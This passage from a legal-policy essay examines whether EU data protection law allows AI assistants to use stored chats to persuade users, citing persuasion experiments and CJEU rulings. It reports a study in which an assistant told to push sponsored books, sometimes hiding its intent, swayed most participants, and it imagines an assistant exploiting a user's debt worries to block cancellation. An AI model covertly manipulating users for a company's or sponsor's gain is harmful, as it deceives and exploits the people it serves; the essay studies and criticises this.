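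Rahman and colleagues found that tailoring did help. They asked 240 people in the United States who had invested in shares to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The researchers used real market data, hid the companies' names, and chose companies for which several rankings were reasonable. Each participant then discussed the choice with an assistant that argued for a ranking assigned in advance. For half of the participants, the assistant connected its arguments to their circumstances and values. Tailoring did not change its recommendation or evidence.

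With this tailoring, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. Tailored conversations also moved people further towards the assistant's ranking, by an average of 1.48 compared with 0.98, on a scale where the greatest possible distance was 4. Matching the assistant's style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested.

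Tailoring changed the order in which people ranked the shares but not how likely they said they were to invest in them. No one risked any money, and it is easier to change someone's mind when the options are close. Still, many decisions people bring to an assistant are between close options. Rahman and colleagues note that in June 2026 ChatGPT began to let users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" for later advice. If Marta asked it to compare two reasonable loans and one lender had paid for a recommendation, knowledge of her finances might be enough to sway her toward that lender.

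The participants noticed that the assistant was tailored and reported that it influenced them more, but they did not rate it as more correct, trustworthy or likeable. OpenAI's report that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust is therefore little reassurance that ads did not affect what users chose.

### Advice over five days

Those experiments took place in single sessions, whereas Marta has used her assistant for months. Akbulut and colleagues followed 992 people through five daily conversations about their relationships. One group talked to a model that received summaries of their earlier conversations, another to a model with a profile based on a long questionnaire about their lives, and a third to a model with no personal information. The models gave advice but had no product to sell or hidden position to defend.

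At the end of the first day, people in both personalised groups reported being moderately less willing to follow the advice than people in the third group, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The memory group's model had no earlier conversations to draw on that day, but it already had instructions to personalise, so its style may have put people off. Willingness then rose in all three groups, fastest in the questionnaire group. By the fifth day the gap had narrowed considerably, which a one-day experiment would have missed.

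Talking to the assistant repeatedly mattered more than personalisation for most outcomes. People in all three groups came to see the model as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. But the number of personal disclosures in people's messages grew faster in the memory group than in the group without personalisation. The average difference was small, at 3.34 disclosures against 3.04, and fell just short of statistical significance. If memory does encourage disclosure, it gives the company more material to personalise later answers with, and five days would show only the start of that process.

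In a final task about unusual uses for a household object, the memory group also accepted more of the model's plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. This result was exploratory, and accepting reasonable ideas is hardly a sign of manipulation. Of these studies, this one is the closest to Marta's experience of an assistant that remembers her, but it cannot show what would happen if the assistant used its memory to pursue the company's goals.

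### A sponsored book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested an assistant that served a seller. They asked 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue, and randomly labelled one in five of the displayed books as sponsored for the purposes of the study. Among participants who used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. Among those who used a chat assistant that listed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the assistant to persuade people to choose the sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2%.

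The assistant had hardly any personal data, so this result does not show how powerful such data are. Participants had answered questions about their age, education and reading habits, but the prompts contained neither these answers nor any profile or purchase history. Salvi and colleagues use "personalisation" to mean linking a book to tastes the person had mentioned, which the assistant did far more often for sponsored books than for others. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where this difference was greater, but the researchers did not vary the difference separately, so they could not establish that it caused the choice.

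Two other techniques were more strongly associated with success. The assistant added warnings and reservations about the books it was not promoting, and it described those books in a flat, perfunctory way. An assistant could use the same techniques to sell Marta the sponsor's mattress, knowing only that she wanted a mattress. It could describe the rivals in a few dull words and mention that some people find them too firm.

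When the researchers warned participants that the assistant would promote certain products and labeled those products as sponsored, 55.5% still chose one, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels, a drop too small to rule out chance. In another condition, the researchers told the assistant to hide its intention. It persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but only 14.6% of participants reported noticing any bias.

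OpenAI's labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers are more like the condition in which the assistant only listed sponsored books first, which had little effect. The experiment suggests that keeping advertisers out of the answers protects users better than labelling a recommendation inside one. But the books were cheap and participants did not pay for them, and people choosing a €1,200 mattress would probably look more closely.

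Salvi and colleagues point out that they assigned sponsorship at random, whereas a real advertiser could match products to people, and that combining matching with personalisation might have stronger effects. Matching seems likely to increase sales, because people more readily buy what they already want. The experiment doesn't show whether information about the customer would also make the sales pitch itself more persuasive.

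### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers compared. Yazan and colleagues describe political experiments by Lin and others in which personalisation at first appeared to be the most effective strategy. When Lin's team added a group that received no personalised answers, the difference between the groups was not significant. In a well-known study by Costello and others, conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but every conversation was personalised, so the study does not show whether personalisation contributed to the effect.

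The relevance of the information probably matters more than the amount. A person's hobby has nothing to do with a flood budget, so an analogy from gardening gives her no new reason to reject the budget. Her income and her wish for security do affect which shares she should prefer. The assistant in the investment experiment could show people why an argument applied to them, while the one in the flood experiment could only present it in familiar terms. This could explain the two results, but it remains a guess because the experiments also differed in their tasks and in what they measured.

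If it is right, demographic details are a poor guide to what a company could do with Marta's notes. Her age and education are weak evidence of whether she will renew, but her debts, her hope of clearing them by next summer and the number of times she has opened the budget planner are directly relevant to that decision.

Using personal details may also do less to change political views than to influence purchases. People often hold political views firmly, and according to Yazan and colleagues, personalisation had an effect in the debates with GPT-4 only where opinions were weak or moderate. Someone choosing between two similar products may have no settled view. But the participants in the flood experiment had no earlier opinion on the barrier either, and tailoring did not help there, so a lack of prior opinion cannot be the whole explanation.

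The assistants were also unusually open about what they knew. In the flood experiment, the assistant announced that it would explain things based on the person's background. In the investment experiment, it was instructed to name a fact about the person and connect it to the argument in the same sentence. This made the tailoring easy for researchers to verify, but also gave participants a chance to resist it. A company's assistant could use the data without mentioning it. For example, it might show Marta the monthly price before the annual one because she worries about large payments, and never bring up her debts. The experiments could therefore underestimate the effect of hidden tailoring.

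The effect of stored data may also be smaller, because people usually tell an assistant what matters to them when they ask for help. If Marta writes that she is cancelling because she can't afford the subscription, the assistant knows about her money worries without any stored notes. Much of the persuasive effect that seems to come from memory could therefore come from the current conversation. A purpose limit on stored data would not prevent the assistant from using her latest message against her unless the limit also covered that message.

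Present evidence suggests that a company would gain more by telling its assistant to sell than by giving it information about the customer. This supports the case for a law that limits persuasion itself. The case for requiring separate permission for persuasion still stands, because it rests on what Marta agreed to and would hold even if the pitch failed. But its supporters should not promise that limiting data would remove most of an assistant's power to persuade.

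### The missing experiment

In none of these experiments did an assistant have months of a person's own conversations and instructions to steer that person towards something the company wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues tested steering, but with only a short profile. Akbulut and colleagues used real conversation history, but only from the previous few days and without steering. The assistant in the book experiment had a seller's goal but no stored data. All the experiments used text, so they also don't show how much more persuasive an assistant might be if it could hear that a user sounded tired.

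Researchers could test this directly by recruiting people who had used an assistant for at least several months and agreed to let them use their histories. They would tell the assistant to promote the same offer to everyone, but give it the stored history for only a random half of the participants. Everything else would stay the same, including what people said in the current conversation. The researchers would then count renewals or purchases, and check weeks later whether people still thought they had chosen well. A third group, whose assistant had the history but no instruction to sell, would show how much of the effect came from ordinary good advice.

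University researchers would find this hard to test because they seldom have access to such histories and would need a company's cooperation to change how its assistant used them. A company that runs an assistant has the histories and the subscribers, and can show different versions of the assistant to different people. It could learn the answer from a routine product test and would have no general obligation to publish it.

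## Is persuasion compatible with the purpose the data were given for?

The GDPR's purpose rule concerns how the purpose of a sales pitch relates to the company's purpose in collecting the data. The mixed results of the persuasion experiments are therefore relevant to only one part of the rule, the likely consequences for the customer.

### Three routes to a new purpose

Article 5(1)(b) forbids only incompatible uses, so a company can use Marta's chats for something new if that use is compatible with the original purpose. Otherwise, it needs either her consent or an EU or national law that allows the change and is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public objectives. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* describes a case about such a law, in which a party to a Swedish civil lawsuit faced an order to produce a staff register originally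 compiled for tax inspections. A law of this kind seems very unlikely to help a company sell subscriptions.

Without consent or such a law, the company has to apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4). It must take five factors into account:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, especially whether they include special-category data
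- the possible consequences for the person
- whether there are appropriate safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

The GDPR does not assign weights to these factors, and the list is not exhaustive. Recital 50, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, adds people's reasonable expectations based on their relationship with the company. The company makes the assessment itself, but Article 5(2) requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance.

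### A test database in Hungary

In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (*Digi*, 2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained how to use the factors. Digi was a Hungarian internet and television provider. After a server failure in April 2018, it copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a separate database to run tests and correct errors. It forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019, an "ethical hacker" told Digi that he had gained access to data on about 322,000 people, and sent a line from the test database as proof. The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints (about €248,000), finding that the company had kept the copy for nearly 18 months without any purpose.

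Digi argued that the copy served the same purpose as the original database because it kept subscribers' data accessible while staff fixed the errors. The authority considered testing and error correction a separate purpose. The CJEU relied on the Hungarian court's account that Digi had made the copy to run tests and correct errors. It compared that purpose with the original one, which was to conclude and perform subscription contracts.

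In Digi, the CJEU held that purpose limitation did not rule out copying customer data into a test database if the new use was compatible with the original purpose under Article 6(4) of the GDPR. It found a specific link between testing and the customers' contracts, because errors in the customer database could harm the service they had paid for. Customers could also legitimately expect such work. Nothing before the court indicated that the data were sensitive, that the copying itself had harmed anyone or that safeguards were missing, but it left the Hungarian court to check these points. Digi could not keep the copy for longer than the tests and corrections required, even if it had simply forgotten to delete it.

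According to the CJEU's judgment, the factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original and new purposes, while leaving companies some flexibility in managing data they already hold.

*GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, an article by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that the Hungarian court later annulled the authority's first decision. The CJEU told national courts to consider all the circumstances, but the article suggests that meeting just one of the factors may be enough. That can't be right as a general rule, because a company could then justify any sales pitch by encrypting the notes it used.

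### Whether a compatible use needs its own legal ground

Under Recital 50, a compatible use requires "no legal basis separate from that which allowed the collection". Read literally, this means if the company's contract with Marta allowed it to collect her chats, the contract also covers any compatible use of them.

The opposing reading rests on the regulation's articles, which a recital can help interpret but cannot override. Article 6(1) makes processing lawful "only if and to the extent that" one of its six grounds applies, and has no exception for compatible uses. The Article 29 Working Party had also treated compatibility and a legal ground as separate requirements under the 1995 directive. In Digi, the CJEU quoted the recital, then repeated that any processing must follow the principles in Article 5 and meet one of the conditions in Article 6. It did not decide whether the original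 ground can satisfy Article 6 for a new use.

The two readings can be reconciled if the original ground carries over only to uses that it can support. The CJEU noted that processing without consent must be necessary for whatever the ground covers. Repairing a customer database may well be necessary to perform a contract, but persuading the customer to renew it is not. On this interpretation, recital 50 means the company doesn't need a new ground for uses close to the original one, but it does little to justify using the data in a sales pitch.

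### The four uses under the five factors

The result depends on the original purpose, which in law is the purpose the company stated, not the one Marta had in mind. The table applies the factors to her four cases, assuming the company told users that it collects chats "to answer your questions and help you with tasks". Digi concerned a test database, so the table applies the law to cases that no court or regulator has decided.

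| Factor | Explaining interest | Coaching on her debts | Keeping her subscription | Selling the mattress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the stated purpose | Same purpose | Same purpose while the goal is hers | Weak, since it serves the company's revenue | Very weak, since it serves a sponsor |
| Context and relationship | She asked to understand | She set the goal | She confided in a helper, not a seller | She confided in a helper, and an outsider is paying |
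| Nature of the data | Preference for short answers | Debts | Debts | Sleep, probably health data |
| Possible consequences | Better understanding | Progress, or unwelcome pressure | Months of fees she may not need to pay | A large purchase on credit |
| Useful safeguards | Letting her correct the note | Checking that the goal still stands | Keeping her chats out of sales | Keeping her chats out of advertising |
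| Likely result | No test needed | No test needed, or an easy pass | Incompatible if it uses her chats about money | Incompatible |

The explanation is the easiest case. The company collected Marta's chats to help her, and short steps help her, so there is no new purpose to test. If a regulator treated tailoring as a separate purpose, the company could argue that it is linked to the original one, as in Digi, because an explanation she can't follow is a defect in the service. The nature of the data could still be a problem. A note that she prefers short steps is harmless, but a note that she has trouble concentrating might be health data, even though both would lead to the same answer.

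Coaching Marta on her debts stays within the stated purpose only as long as she still wants to pay off her cards. Coaching her on sleep, which she never asked for, would need more justification from the start. The purpose would still be close to the original one, and she might welcome the advice, but the company would be using more sensitive data for a goal it chose itself.

The company's best argument for the subscription pitch is that, as in Digi, customer data collected under a subscription contract have an obvious link to keeping the subscription going. But the test database helped Digi deliver a service that customers had already bought, while the pitch is meant to secure the next payment. Marta's relationship with the assistant also weakens the argument. She mentioned her debts to get help with a budget, and few people would expect an adviser to use that to keep them paying for the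 advice.

The answer could change if the company used different data. Reminding Marta that she opened the budget planner twenty times last month requires only a usage count, which the company needs anyway to run her account. The count is more closely related to her subscription than her worry about money is, and it reveals less about her. A customer might also expect such a reminder when she cancels. A regulator could reasonably accept the reminder while rejecting a pitch based on her worry.

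Under the GDPR, the message Marta has just typed is personal data, just as a stored note about her is. If she writes that she is cancelling because she can't afford the subscription, the company can use that message to offer her a cheaper plan, which responds to the problem she described. Using it to work out which fear would make her stay is a different purpose. The GDPR's purpose limit can therefore apply to persuasion that uses only the current conversation, although this would leave fewer traces than looking up an old note.

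The consequences of the pitch are harder to assess because experiments disagree on whether tailoring a message makes it more persuasive. A regulator therefore could not assume that the note about Marta's debts would change her decision. The consequences also go beyond lost money. If customers learn that the company uses their worries against them, some will stop asking for help with debt.

Safeguards do less to justify persuasion than they do for most new uses of data. Encryption and coded names protect Marta's data from outsiders, but the company's own assistant must still identify her to tailor its pitch. Blocking the part of the system that handles cancellations from retrieving her chats would be a more relevant safeguard, but it can hardly justify the objectionable use, because it would prevent that use altogether.

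The mattress recommendation fails on nearly every factor. The company might reply that a better mattress would help Marta sleep, so recommending one fits its purpose of helping her. That argument might work if she had asked for advice and the assistant had compared mattresses, later bedtimes and a visit to her doctor without regard to payment. But the sponsor's payment gives the company a reason to recommend the mattress whether or not it is the best answer. A clear label would make the recommendation more honest and count as a safeguard, but it would not create a link between advertising and the help for which the company collected her chats.

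### Debts and sleep

Marta's debts, unlike her bad nights, are not among the special categories in Article 9. They still count under the compatibility test, because Article 6(4) requires a company to consider the nature of the data, and special categories are only one example of what that covers. Information about money troubles can embarrass a person and help a seller exploit her. A company may therefore have trouble justifying a new use of it, but the GDPR does not prohibit the use outright.

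Article 9 prohibits companies from processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A new use of the data would need an exception even if it passed the compatibility test. The original use needs one too, even if the company only stores a note about Marta's health to help her.

That makes it important to know when an ordinary remark becomes health data. The CJEU addressed inferred information in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), known as OT. A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and a public commission published most of each declaration online. A declaration could include the name of a spouse or partner. The name was not sensitive in itself, but a reader could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it. The CJEU held that publishing data that can indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation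 counts as processing special-category data.

In OT, the CJEU rejected an argument that would have left health data with weaker protection. Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs, but data "concerning" health, which might suggest that data need a more direct connection to health to be covered. The court disagreed, partly because the GDPR's definition of health data refers to data that "reveal" something about a person's health. The ruling was about sexual orientation, but this reasoning extends to health.

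Two years later, in *Lindenapotheke*, the CJEU took a similarly broad approach to online orders for non-prescription medicines sold only by pharmacies. *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, a commentary on the judgment, explains that the orders counted as health data even though customers might be buying for someone else. "A certain degree of probability" that the medicine was for the customer was enough. The commentary warns that such a wide definition could deter companies too strongly.

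If a medicine order counts as health data, Marta's statement that she has been sleeping badly probably does too. She was talking about herself, and the statement describes her physical or mental condition more directly than an order does. A note that she has slept badly for weeks would be hard to exclude, and so would an inference that she is anxious. A court might treat a single remark about noisy neighbours differently, since everyone has a bad night now and then.

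The broad definition could also cover what the application infers from the information about her debts. A message about credit cards reveals nothing about health by itself, but if the application combined it with the times of her late-night messages and concluded that she was depressed, that conclusion would be health data. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) mentions the use of recordings from voice-operated devices to train systems that predict a speaker's health, and counts it among the reuses that can bring benefits. The same technique could be used to infer Marta's state of mind from a spoken request for a recipe.

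Taken to its extreme, this reasoning would make almost any long chat history special-category data, because someone could infer an illness from it, and the category would then hardly separate sensitive data from the rest. A workable test would be whether the company draws the sensitive conclusion or uses the data in a way that depends on that conclusion. Showing Marta a mattress because she sleeps badly clearly does depend on it. However, the judgments do not adopt this limit, and a company that relied on it would be taking a risk.

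### Pooling everything for advertising

Advertising faces other restrictions besides the compatibility test. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, sued Meta over its use of his data on Facebook. He had never stated his sexual orientation on his profile, but he regularly received advertisements aimed at gay people. According to *Opinion of Advocate General Rantos* (2024), the advice one of the court's legal advisers gave before the judgment, the advertisements came from an analysis of his interests. Meta could also collect information about people's visits to other websites.

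In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the CJEU held that an online social network may not pool all the personal data it obtains, on and off its platform, and use them for targeted advertising without any time limit or distinction between types of data. The court relied on data minimisation, which limits data to what is necessary for their purpose, and did not apply the compatibility test. datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, reports that the court considered unlimited storage for targeted advertising always disproportionate but left national courts to judge shorter periods.

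Schrems mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion in 2019 while criticising Meta's use of such data. The CJEU held that this did not authorise Meta to process other data about his orientation for advertising. Rantos had gone further in his advice, arguing that even data someone has clearly made public remain subject to purpose limitation. If Marta complained about her sleep on a public forum, that would not give the company general permission to use what she had told its assistant.

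Applied to an assistant, the judgment would prevent a company from searching everything Marta has ever written for a way to sell her a mattress. Limiting the search to a set period might not be enough, since the company must also distinguish between types of data. It could, for example, use only recent chats about shopping and leave out those about money or health. The same principle applies to other purposes, including the subscription pitch, but the ruling concerned targeted advertising, so a court would have to decide how much history a company may use for those purposes.

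Rantos suggested that behavioural data are generally more intrusive than fixed facts such as age, that passive behaviour such as visiting a page is more intrusive than clicking "Like", and that data from outside the platform are more intrusive than data from within it. These distinctions only partly fit an assistant. A message to an assistant is active behaviour on the company's own platform, so the last two distinctions would class it as less intrusive, yet Marta's account of her debts reveals far more than a click. The messages in her connected email account are easier to classify, because they come from outside the platform.

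Biega and Finck found that more data often improves personalised services only up to a point. They cite research in which adding more information about users brought diminishing improvements in personalised search, and simulations in which recommendations stayed good even after researchers shuffled data between users' profiles. Neither result comes from an assistant with memory, but a company that wanted to use ten years of chats could not simply assert that its assistant needed them all to work better.

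The case returned to Austria, where the Supreme Court gave its final judgment in November 2025. AFP's *Austria rules against Meta in marathon online privacy case* (2025) reported that the court prohibited personalised advertising without consent. *Austrian Supreme Court* (2025), from noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, adds that Meta could not avoid Article 9 by arguing that it did not collect sensitive data deliberately or could not technically separate them from the rest. This matters for assistants because an application that stores notes in ordinary sentences has no separate health field to exclude.

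### Naming personalisation from the start

A company can try to avoid the compatibility test by naming "personalisation" as its purpose before it collects any data, then treating the subscription pitch as part of that purpose. Digi offers some support for this, because the CJEU held there that compatibility is an issue only if the later purpose differs from the original one.

But Digi also tried to describe its new purpose in terms that matched the old one, and the CJEU did not start from that description. It compared the concrete activities, which were testing a database and performing contracts. A court that did the same here would compare helping Marta with her budget and discouraging her from cancelling, and calling both "personalisation" would not make them identical. The Working Party's 2013 opinion indicates that a purpose as vague as improving her experience would probably also fail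 the requirement that purposes be specific.

A more candid company could state at the outset that it uses what people say about their worries to persuade them to renew. Then there would be no change of purpose, and Article 6(4) would not protect Marta. This is a gap in the test, because a use can be unwelcome even if the company announced it in advance. The company would still need a legal ground for the pitch and an exception under Article 9 for any health data. Data minimisation would also apply. The CJEU limited the data Meta could use for advertising, even though advertising was its business model and not a purpose it added later. Article 13 would also require the company to tell Marta about this purpose when it obtained data from her, and she might then choose not to mention her debts.

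A new purpose also does not apply automatically to old data. The CJEU said in Digi that a company must identify its purposes no later than when it collects the data. A chat from spring 2026, for example, predates the advertising purpose in OpenAI's European policy. OpenAI relies on consent to use such chats for personalised ads, and valid consent would make the compatibility test unnecessary. A company without consent would have to apply the test to everything it had collected before adding the new purpose, including any notes its system later derived from older conversations.

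## Which legal ground could cover it in Europe, and can consent supply one?

Even a company that announces a sales purpose before it collects any data needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6(1) of the GDPR. Three of these cover legal duties, threats to someone's life and public tasks, so they don't cover selling subscriptions. That leaves contract, legitimate interests and consent.

In 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, relied in turn on contract, legitimate interests and consent as legal grounds for personalised advertising. In January, the Irish regulator fined it €390 million after finding that its contract with users did not cover such advertising. Meta switched to legitimate interests in April, the CJEU rejected that ground in July, and Meta began asking for consent in November.

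### Contract

The July judgment was *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, had ordered Meta to stop combining Facebook users' data with data from its other services and from outside websites unless users consented. The CJEU held that a contract can justify only processing that is "objectively indispensable" for a purpose integral to what the company has promised the user. The company must show that it could not deliver the main thing the contract is for without the processing, and that it has no workable, less intrusive alternative. Processing does not qualify just because it is useful or mentioned in the contract.

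The CJEU applied this standard to personalisation. It accepted that personalised content is useful to people, but thought a social network could offer an equivalent service without it, and left the German court to confirm this.

On this reasoning, contract is a weak ground for general memory. ChatGPT and Gemini both keep working when a user turns memory off, so OpenAI and Google would struggle to show that memory is indispensable. They could reply that Marta's repayment plan would be useless if she had to explain her debts again every week. The judgment gives this reply some support, because the CJEU said that each service in a contract needs its own assessment. If Marta asks the assistant to track her repayments until next summer, it has to remember them, as it does any note she asks it to keep. But ChatGPT saved nearly all the notes in Dash and colleagues' study without being asked, and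 those would be harder to defend on this ground.

Persuading Marta to renew fails the test, because the company can deliver everything she has paid for without it. Adding a line about "encouraging continued use" to the terms of service would not change that. The mattress has even less to do with what the company owes her.

Contract could be the legal ground when the customer is buying persuasion, since persuasion can then be indispensable to the service. For example, a service that helps people stop smoking might promise to argue with them when they waver, and to do that well it must know why they wanted to quit. But information about a person's smoking may be health data, and Article 9 has no general exception for contracts, so the service would probably need explicit consent as well.

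### Legitimate interests

Companies have good reason to prefer legitimate interests as a legal ground because it doesn't require the user's permission. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators and replaced the Article 29 Working Party, explained how to apply it to AI models in *Opinion 28/2024* (December 2024). A company can rely on this ground only if it passes all three steps of a test.

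The company first has to identify an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB's examples include developing a conversational agent to assist users. Keeping customers would probably qualify too. In *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennis Bond* (2024), which concerned a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors, the CJEU held that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate if it is not contrary to the law.

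The company must then show that it needs the data and could not pursue the interest in a less intrusive way. The CJEU pointed out that the tennis association could have asked its members first. Marta's company could remind her how often she used the budget planner, or offer the same discount to everyone who cancels.

The last step is to weigh the company's interest against Marta's interests and rights, taking into account what she could reasonably expect. In the Meta case, the CJEU held that people cannot reasonably expect personalised advertising without their consent, even on a free social network, so their interests overrode Meta's. Marta pays for her assistant and told it about her debts to get help, so she has even less reason to expect a sales pitch based on them.

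The company can hardly claim to need the note about Marta's debts if tailoring adds as little to persuasion as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political opinions. If tailoring adds as much as it did in the investment experiment, the company has a stronger claim of necessity, but the greater effect on Marta also counts against the company when its interests are weighed against hers.

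Safeguards can tip the balance, but the EDPB counts only those that go beyond what the GDPR already requires. Encrypting Marta's notes would not count, because security is already required, but letting her opt out of having her chats used for sales, before the first pitch, might count.

Explaining interest in short steps and coaching Marta while the goal is still hers should both pass all three steps of the legitimate interests test. A renewal reminder based on a usage count could pass too, but one based on her worry about money probably could not. The mattress recommendation has a further problem because information about her bad nights is probably health data, and legitimate interests is not a valid ground for using health data under Article 9.

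The opinion offers less protection against persuasion a company has learned from other people. Suppose the company unlawfully trained a model on Marta's chats, but the finished model contained no personal data. The EDPB considered that the unlawful training should not affect the model's later operation. The company would still need a legal ground for processing what Tomas tells the assistant, but he could not object on the basis that Marta's chats had been used unlawfully.

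### The right to object

When a company relies on legitimate interests, Article 21 gives people a right to object. Marta would normally have to give reasons based on her own situation, and the company could continue if it had compelling grounds that overrode her interests. If she objects to direct marketing, however, she needs no reason, and the company must stop using her data for marketing, including any profiling for that purpose. It must also tell her about this right, separately from other information, no later than its first communication with her.

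The GDPR does not define direct marketing, but a renewal pitch written for one customer seems to qualify. A company might argue that a reply in a chat is customer service rather than marketing. If regulators accepted that, the company could avoid customers' objections to direct marketing by moving its pitches from email into the assistant.

The right also depends on Marta noticing the marketing. An email headed "20% off" is easy to recognise, but advice that favours staying subscribed may look like any other answer.

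### Consent

Consent could cover any of the four uses, but it must be explicit for those involving health data. Under Article 4(11) it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and under Article 7 it must be as easy to withdraw as to give. In *Planet49* (2019), the CJEU held that users of a lottery website did not consent to advertising cookies by leaving a pre-ticked box ticked. A memory setting that is on by default has much the same defect.

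A single switch labelled "personalisation" is also a poor way to get consent to persuasion. Marta has to leave it on to get help with her repayment plan, and the company could then treat that as permission to use her debts in a sales pitch. Under Recital 43, consent is presumed not to be free if people cannot agree separately to different operations where separate consent would be appropriate. The CJEU similarly said in the Meta case that users must be able to refuse particular processing that the contract does not require without giving up the whole service. ChatGPT's separate setting for using past chats and memory in ads is better in this respect, but OpenAI has no equivalent setting for answers that promote its own subscriptions.

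Marta also has to know what she is agreeing to, but she cannot foresee everything the company will infer about her. She might let the assistant use what she said about money without expecting it to combine this with the times of her messages and infer that she gives in more easily when tired. The company may not foresee this either. beck-live's *Digital Omnibus* notes that it is often hard to predict what an AI system will derive from data. The company could limit consent to what Marta has actually said, and ask again before using an inference to sell to her. Repeated requests would be tedious if it wanted to use a new inference every day, but it could also choose not to use inferences for sales.

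Consent may also be invalid if people who refuse are charged. In *Opinion 08/2024* (April 2024), the EDPB concluded that consent would be invalid in most cases where large online platforms let users choose only between accepting behavioural advertising and paying. It urged platforms to consider a free alternative with less intrusive advertising, but did not rule out fees altogether. The CJEU had accepted in the Meta case that a company may offer an equivalent service without the extra processing "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

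ChatGPT's European ads are fairly close to what the EDPB recommended, since people who refuse personalised ads can keep using the free plan with generic ones. The reasoning in the EDPB's opinion also applies to persuasive assistants, although the opinion did not deal with them. If Marta's company charged €5 a month to keep her worries about money out of its sales pitches, people short of money would be the most likely to refuse the fee, and they are also the people such a pitch is designed to influence.

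### What an honest request would say

To obtain valid consent for the subscription pitch, the company would have to describe it plainly. It might write:

"When you try to cancel, our assistant will search what you have told it, including your worries about money, for the argument most likely to make you stay. We do this because we earn €20 a month from your subscription. If you say no, the assistant will help you as it does now. You can change your answer on this page at any time."

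Marta would have little reason to say yes. She might well accept a similar request for coaching, such as "When you ask about spending, we will remind you of your plan to clear your cards, even if you would rather not hear it." Some people might agree to sales messages because they like hearing about discounts. If most people refused the sales messages and a few accepted them, that would suggest the question was fair.

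The company should show everyone the same fixed text when it asks for consent. If the assistant wrote the request, it could use what it knows about Marta to get her to agree to further persuasion, and her consent would be hard to call free. For example, it might mention a discount after she had complained about a bill, or ask when she was tired.

Even an honest request for consent would not make Marta much better at resisting the pitch. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, a warning and clear labels did not reliably change how many people chose a sponsored book. Someone who consents because she thinks she can ignore a sales pitch may overestimate her resistance.

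If Marta later withdrew her consent, the company would have to stop using her chats for sales. Under Article 17, it would generally also have to delete data it held only on the basis of that consent, such as a record of which pitches had worked on her. It could keep the note about her debts for the repayment plan if it had another legal ground for doing so.

### Memory on the user's own device

The ePrivacy Directive may require consent even where the GDPR would accept a different ground. Article 5(3), best known for cookie banners, generally requires consent before anyone stores information on a person's device or reads information already stored there. The exception relevant here covers storage or access that is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested.

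In *Memory as cookies?*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) argue that this rule covers AI memory kept on a phone or computer, as with OpenClaw, an agent that writes what it remembers to disk. Such memory is information that the software stores on the user's device and later reads. It also does much of what cookies do, such as recognising a user and personalising a service.

The comparison works best when the information reaches the company, as it does with tracking cookies, and is less certain if the notes never leave Marta's phone. Where the rule applies, the exception could cover a note she asked the assistant to keep, but reading that note to write a sales pitch is not strictly necessary for anything she requested.

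The argument does not apply to notes that a company keeps only on its own servers. Zhang and Zhu warn that if local memory carries heavier legal duties than cloud memory, companies may avoid local memory even where it protects privacy better. They suggest extending the exceptions to cover memory. If lawmakers did so, they would need to limit the exceptions to the help the user asked for, or a company could store notes for coaching and then use them for advertising.

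### The proposed AI clause

The EU may soon make it easier for AI companies to rely on legitimate interests. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It would add Article 88c to the GDPR, covering processing "in the context of the development and operation of an AI system", as quoted in SealMetrics' *AI Act amendments*. Companies could rely on legitimate interests for such processing "where appropriate", unless another law required consent or the person's interests outweighed theirs. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, they would still have to show that they needed the data, pass a balancing test and offer an unconditional right to object.

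The member states at first rejected the clause in the Council. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that it had been removed from a compromise text dated 15 April 2026. The idea returned in the preamble to a draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Under recital 33a, processing for AI "may be regarded as carried out for a legitimate interest of the controller". A recital carries less weight than an article, and in September industry groups complained in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that this gave businesses too little certainty. That month the clause reappeared as Article 88bis in a leaked draft from the Irish presidency of the Council, which noyb's *KI* (2026) made public.

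The member states adopted their negotiating position, including Article 88bis, on 21 October. Under this position, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), companies could rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when they develop or operate an AI system or model, but the balancing test would still apply.

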